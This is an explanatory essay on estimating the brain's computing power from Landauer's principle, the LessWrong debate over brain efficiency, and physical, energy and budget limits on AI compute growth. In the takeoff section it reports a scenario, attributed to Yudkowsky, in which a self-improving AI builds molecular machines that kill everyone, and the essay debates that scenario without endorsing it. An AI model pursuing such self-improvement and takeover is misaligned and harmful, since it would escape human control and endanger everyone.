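According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, Frank found it reasonable to use Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the number of bits the brain could be erasing. But he was reluctant to estimate the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's abilities, because he is not a neuroscientist and scientists understand too little about which processes in the brain matter for thinking. The FLOP/s figures are Carlsmith's inferences, and Frank did not endorse them.

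He also suggested that logic operations might be a better unit than FLOP/s. Riedel made the same suggestion, since logic operations are more directly connected to erasures. The choice can make a large difference. In 2004 Frank assumed about 100,000 logic operations per FLOP for high-precision arithmetic. If each of those erased one bit, a limit of 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second would allow only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

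Frank thought some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computing, such as the chemical reactions close to equilibrium that help keep a cell stable, and the gradual changes by which the brain learns. These processes might dissipate less than kT per useful operation, in which case a count based on the Landauer limit would miss them. He knew of no evidence that they matter to thinking, and none that rules this out.

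He told Open Philanthropy that, as a first approximation, it was reasonable to assume that reversible effects would add only a little to the work of simulating a brain. He saw no sign of anything like reversible engineering in biology. Engineers can use inertia to carry a signal at close to the speed of light with little loss, whereas the brain relies on diffusion. He leaned weakly towards the view that a digital model of cognition could leave reversible effects out, but he was not confident about it.

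Carlsmith also took his definition of a computation from Frank's work on the foundations of Landauer's principle, and quoted Frank's MIRI interview on how precise reversible hardware would have to be. He estimated that the chips of 2020 used 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit per erasure, and expected progress to level off at between 10³ and 10⁵ times. According to the endnotes published by Open Philanthropy, he read these figures by eye from a chart in a talk Frank gave in 2017. Frank's chart cited the chip industry's 2015 roadmap, so the range is largely the industry's own forecast. The later roadmap that Frank and Edwards used is consistent with that range, since a typical signal energy of 1,250 electron volts is about 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

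### How much does the limit affect the final estimate?

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. The first figure comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and an average neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

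The limit method matters only to the second figure, where it is one argument among several. Its lowest result, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's principle here was like using the world's population to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He thought the true figure was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower.

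Still, a loose limit can count against extreme claims. Some neuroscientists think a computer might have to simulate the brain's chemistry in detail to reproduce its abilities. Open Philanthropy's endnotes cite estimates of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism and 4 × 10²⁹ for one that tracks molecules. The molecular estimate is more than 50 million times the erasure budget. If Carlsmith's two assumptions are even roughly right, most of what that simulation tracks can't be useful computing. Wolpert considered the calculation a legitimate rough bound that anyone proposing much more than 10²² FLOP/s would need to address. But he said a rigorous version would take a large research project, partly because the brain constantly takes in new information while its entropy changes little.

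AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, does not appear to have published an estimate based on the Landauer limit. Carlsmith thanks the group for sharing unpublished research on comparing brains with computers, and uses its estimate of communication within the brain. AI Impacts treated neurons as points in a network and estimated that signals travel from one to another 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ times a second. Supercomputers do roughly 500 to 600 FLOPs for each comparable step when they search a network. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not examined the method closely and gave it little weight.

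### Is the brain close to the thermodynamic limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, used the same physics in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) to argue that the brain is already close to the limits for a practical computer of its power. In 2023 he used this argument to dispute an estimate by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of thermodynamic limits.

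Cannell started from the reliability limit, which he put at about 1 electron volt per bit, citing Frank among his sources. He thinks synapses are analog devices that represent numbers by amounts of charge. He then estimated that such a device needs about 6,000 electron volts to do the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, plus more for wiring.

A LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell had misapplied Frank's paper. In the passage Cannell relied on, Frank assumes for the moment that all the energy representing a bit becomes heat when the bit is erased, but in the next section he explains that a machine can recover part of that energy. DaemonicSigil concluded that only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the erasure is, and that a digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle dissipate less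 than 0.32 electron volts. Moving information doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

Cannell answered that he had been discussing conventional computers, which turn all their signal energy into heat, and that he had cited three other sources for the same figure. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. But he maintained that an energy use of kT ln 2 is possible only with nearly unlimited time and an error rate of 50%.

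Frank's work supports each of them on a different point. Cannell's figure of 1 electron volt matches Frank's for irreversible devices. Frank's distinction between signal energy and heat contradicts the claim about errors, but Cannell is right about the time. Cannell also said that the critics who call Frank's pursuit of practical reversible computing quixotic "are probably correct."

In the LessWrong thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that each spike crossing a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell then has to pump back, along with thousands of ions flowing through membranes. He could not see how this could be within even three orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. His objection had little to do with reversible computing. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because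 it also stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it through learning. He added that precise analog multiplication needs many charged particles. Yudkowsky did not think this explained why the brain needs so many molecules.

The two positions disagree less about the numbers than they seem to. Cannell assumes about 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or about 60,000 electron volts per operation. That is over three million times the Landauer limit for a single bit, but only about ten times his minimum for an analog multiplication. Whether the brain looks wasteful therefore depends mostly on how much computing a synapse does and whether it has to use analog signals, neither of which follows from thermodynamics.

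### What would an efficient brain mean for AI takeoff?

Both sides cared about the argument because it bore on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Cannell describes it, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient and then builds molecular machines that kill everyone. Cannell argued that if the brain is near the practical limits, better hardware can't easily supply a millionfold gain. He thought this also made large software gains less likely, because evolution had shaped the brain's hardware and its learning methods over the same period. He called this second argument "softer and less quantitative." He expected fast but mostly continuous progress, leading to a singularity around 2048.

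His critics replied that a fast takeoff doesn't depend on beating the brain's energy efficiency. One pointed out that rewriting code improves algorithms, which has nothing to do with the thermodynamics of the hardware. Others noted that an AI could use more chips and more power. Data centers aren't subject to the limits that the birth canal and our ancestors' food supply placed on the brain's size and energy use.

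A commenter in the prize thread estimated that an AI that matched a person while using 1,000 times the power of a brain would still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, it would cost $3 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots and that running 250 million such AIs at 20 kilowatts each would take all the power the world produces. He said chip production was "by far the current bottleneck."

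## Do physical limits cap the growth of AI computing power?

The amount of computing done in a year equals the energy used multiplied by the number of operations per joule. Most of the argument about physical limits is about the second factor, which forecasters measure in floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that today's kind of chip could improve about 200-fold. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adopts that figure and adds that a later technology could improve about a millionfold before reaching the Landauer limit.

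### Epoch AI's ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and the energy it needs to charge the wires between them:

E = (Q × N_T) + (C × L × N_W × V²).

E is the energy per FLOP. Q is the heat from one transistor switch, and N_T is the number of switches per FLOP. C is the capacitance of a meter of wire, L the average length of a wire, N_W the number of wires charged per FLOP, and V the voltage. The usual factor of ½ is missing because the formula covers both charging and draining a wire.

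| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates, including one by Frank |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with tenfold overhead |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | One per switch |
| Capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Today's value, down to a tenth of it |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of transistor gates |
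| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | The industry's projection, down to barely practical levels |

The number of switches matters as much as the physics of each switch. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. Real chips carry much more circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

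Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges and found a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The estimate is very uncertain, and their summary for Epoch AI's website gives a range of 50× to 1,000×. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as they report it did for graphics chips over the previous 15 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

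This ceiling is optimistic for work that moves a lot of data, because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. By the same paper's figures, fetching one 16-bit number from memory now takes about as much energy as 500 arithmetic operations. But the estimate excludes analog chips, optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory and reversible computing, any of which might exceed it.

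Frank directly influenced the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who cite his 2005 paper on the physical limits of computing, refer readers to his later work on adiabatic circuits and thank him for discussion and feedback. The midpoint of their range for heat per switch is 42 kT, almost exactly the reliability limit. But they criticize him for publishing a ceiling of about 10 billion double-precision FLOP/J for 2005 technology without a margin of error, which makes it hard to tell whether later chips contradict it.

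### How far away is the Landauer limit?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a self-described rough research note. Its main text does not name Frank, but it draws on his work indirectly through Epoch AI's figure. For technology beyond CMOS, the note starts from the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule and assumes 10 erasures for each 8-bit FLOP, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. This is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ FLOP/J that the note uses as today's level. Reversible computing could raise the ceiling further, but the note does not estimate by how much.

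Ten erasures is a very low count, since the conventional multiplier in Carlsmith's report erases 512 bits. An ordinary circuit also realistically dissipates closer to 40 kT per erasure than kT ln 2. The next table varies both assumptions. The arithmetic is new and comes from neither group.

The last column starts from a current chip, Nvidia's R200. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the chip's peak efficiency at about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. At that precision, the two erasure counts become roughly 5 and 128.

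| Erasures per FLOP | Heat per erasure | Orders of magnitude left, 8-bit, from 10¹³ FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude left, 4-bit, from the R200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (8-bit) or 5 (4-bit) | kT ln 2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 or 5 | 40 kT | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 512 or 128 | kT ln 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 512 or 128 | 40 kT | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Forethought's millionfold headroom shrinks to between 1,000× and 2,000× if both less favorable assumptions hold. Erasing a bit reliably while dissipating only about kT ln 2 requires recovering signal energy, so the millionfold figure depends on part of the technology that Frank advocates, even without fully reversible computing.

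For the R200, Epoch AI's 4-bit ceiling leaves room for about a 190× improvement in efficiency, a tenth of the lowest figure in the last column. Wires and control circuitry account for most of the difference. The R200's efficiency figure is also the manufacturer's peak, which counts operations the chip can skip because a number is zero. Chips running well-tuned AI workloads typically achieve 35% to 50% of their peak speed, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. Sharma assumes 10¹² FLOP/J for real workloads, so using chips better could perhaps improve efficiency by another order of magnitude.

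Some estimates are much larger because they count the energy of many operations instead of one. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times above the thermodynamic minimum, but a single logic gate only 10³ to 10⁶ times above it. The larger figure compares the minimum with the energy a language model uses to produce one token, a short piece of text, which takes about 10¹² FLOPs. Only better software, not better chips, can reduce that number of operations.

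### Can 2× and 200× both be right?

Frank expects ordinary gates to become only about twice as efficient over the next dozen years. Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain is for whole chips and has no date. Numerical precision doesn't explain the gap, because both sides of Epoch AI's comparison use 16-bit arithmetic.

Both estimates draw on the chip industry's roadmap, so its projections can be used in Epoch AI's formula. The roadmap projects that by 2037 the average wire will shorten from about 240 to 190 nanometers and the voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, while the capacitance per meter stays the same. The formula then gives a 1.7-fold fall in the energy to charge a wire, close to Frank's estimate of 2-fold.

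The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges lower the energy per wire about 130-fold. A factor of 8 comes from cutting the voltage to a quarter of a volt, and a factor of 16 from shorter wires with less capacitance. Leaner designs that charge fewer wires per FLOP contribute roughly another 6×. (These factors multiply to more than 200 because they ignore the energy of the transistors themselves and the effect of averaging over wide ranges.)

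Frank would have no reason to reject the gains from leaner designs and lower voltage, since his work with Edwards allows for both. The conflict is over the 16× gain from wires, because Frank and Edwards expect the energy overhead of wiring to remain even when transistors reach the noise limit. Ho and colleagues concede that capacitance per meter has not fallen since at least 2007, and that the industry expects no improvement for another 15 years.

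If wires improve only as much as the roadmap projects and the other quantities are at their midpoints, Epoch AI's formula gives a ceiling of about 60× at 0.25 volts and about 11× at 0.6 volts, so 200× looks generous for any chip now in prospect. The bottom of the voltage range is even harder to defend, because a transistor working at 0.1 volts would leak badly. By the rule Frank used in 2004, it could conduct at most about 46 times better when on than when off.

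Transistor size may limit chip performance before energy does. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometers. In the model, performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip for 32-bit numbers. The model leaves out stacked layers of transistors and the specialized circuits that do most AI arithmetic, so it is a weak guide to when AI chips will stop improving.

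### How much computing would the ceiling allow?

At the 16-bit efficiency ceiling, the world's entire energy use in 2021 would support about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year, roughly ten billion times the computing used to train GPT-4. Even 1% of that energy would allow a training run 100 million times larger than GPT-4's. Ho and colleagues think training runs beyond 10³⁵ FLOP would probably need a radical change such as adiabatic computing.

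Sharma makes a similar calculation with today's hardware. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, equal to 0.24% of the world's primary energy. At 10¹² FLOP/J, the world's whole energy supply would yield 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Sharma concludes that "physical capacity is not what binds." That is right about the planet as a whole, but the calculation doesn't account for how quickly anyone could build the chips and power stations.

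Forethought also counts growth in chip production and better software. It estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now uses. Together, the larger share and the extra energy would allow about five orders of magnitude more computing. But 3,000 times today's energy use is around a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so this figure is an upper limit and a poor guide to what anyone will build.

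The software estimate is larger and less certain. Forethought starts from 10²⁴ FLOP for a human brain's lifetime of learning and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, AI training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten orders of magnitude to the possible efficiency gain, for a middle estimate of 12 in total.

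The gains from software, chip technology and production on Earth add up to 23 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If chip efficiency stopped improving at Epoch AI's 200×, the total would still be about 19 orders of magnitude. A hardware ceiling can therefore stop AI progress only if software also stalls, or if better software depends on experiments that need ever more computing.

In a 2023 report on AI takeoff published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was 10,000×, with anything from 10× to 100 million× plausible. In his model, research spending improves hardware with diminishing returns, and progress can also come from software and larger budgets. A gain of 10,000× is far more than efficiency improvements in ordinary chips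 can supply, but it is well within Forethought's range for software.

Over several decades, efficiency matters more. If data centers repeated the six-million-fold growth of the top supercomputers at constant efficiency, the case Frank ruled out in 2022, they would need more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth provides. Even with a 200-fold efficiency gain, they would need about 70 times as much energy as the world uses now.

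### When does energy become the main cost?

Energy is still a small part of what computing costs. Ho and colleagues priced an H100 at $30,000 in 2023. Running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that used half the energy would save its owner only about 5% of the combined cost, which helps explain why data centers have had little reason to buy reversible chips.

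Electricity's share of the cost of computing will grow if chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. Ho and colleagues note that electricity already costs nearly as much as manufacturing a chip, before the seller's markup. At a given energy price, a limit on efficiency therefore also limits how cheap computing can get. By their figures, computing would become only 11 times cheaper if chips were free but no more efficient. If free chips also reached the 200× ceiling on efficiency gains, it would become a little over 2,000 times cheaper.

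Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines assumed a larger gain. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. That is half as many orders of magnitude as in the previous 60 years. Epoch AI describes her ceiling as a combination of smaller transistors, specialized hardware and economic savings. She broke down the first 144-fold gain, over about 20 years, into 3× from more efficient transistors, 6× from designing chips for deep learning, and 2× each from spreading research costs, lower prices and economies of scale.

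None of those factors is a thermodynamic limit, and the millionfold total is hard to reconcile with such a limit. If energy initially cost a tenth as much as the chip, its cost per FLOP would have to fall about 90,000-fold for computing to become a million times cheaper. That far exceeds Epoch AI's ceiling, even allowing for a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Reaching Cotra's ceiling would therefore require much cheaper energy or a successor to CMOS.

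Cotra called her hardware numbers tentative. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* put the chance that they were too optimistic at about 80%, because prices had recently been halving only every three to four years and physical limits were getting closer. A commenter there added that the cost of a leading chip factory, $17 billion in 2020, doubles about every four years and at that rate would exceed the output of the world economy around 2080. Another replied that each factory also produces more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady.

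Budgets will probably limit growth well before physics does. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest AI training systems have recently grown 3.55× a year, mainly because of rising spending. A system might cost $140 billion in 2028, and continuing the trend would require $770 billion by 2030. Once spending stops rising, growth falls to the rate at which computing gets cheaper, about 1.4× a year. Training systems might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take 22 years to do so again. At that slower rate, a training run of 10³⁵ FLOP would come more than 40 years after 2028.

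The slower rate also depends on better chips. At 1.4× a year, the cost of computing would fall 2,000-fold in about 23 years. Even if chips were free, Epoch AI's ceiling would allow little more than that. If Frank is right about wires, the price trend would have to slow sooner.

### Heat and power supply

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that efficiency gains can't keep offsetting the growth of AI, because useful computing has to run far faster than the slow, idealized process that reaches the Landauer limit. Logic gates typically give off 10⁵ times the minimum heat. Quantum computers don't avoid the problem, because they work near 0.015 K and pumping heat from that temperature into a warm room takes a lot of energy.

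The argument about speed is sound, and the same tradeoff makes adiabatic chips slow. But a gap of 10⁵ also leaves room for improvement, and the cooling problem does not apply to reversible chips at room temperature. If data centers used 100 times as much power as in 2024, they would give off about a quarter as much heat as all of humanity's present energy use. Planetary heating would become a serious constraint at Forethought's upper limits, which are many orders of magnitude beyond the present.

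Efficiency alone won't keep energy use down, though. *Photons = Tokens* describes how cheaper tokens made AI worth using for jobs such as bulk document processing, and argues that the added demand used more energy than the efficiency gains saved. If so, more efficient chips would let AI companies do more computing with the power they have, but wouldn't reduce their need for new power.

The supply of electricity would limit growth sooner than its price. Sharma cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, 2.3 times as much as in 2024. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, it would rise 4.7-fold over the same six years, so data centers could do about 11 times as much computing. To grow 2,000-fold in that time, the largest training systems would also have to take a rising share of the world's data-center power. Sharma estimates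 that AI accounted for 5% to 30% of data-center computing in 2024, so raising that share could increase AI computing by at most another 3× to 20×.
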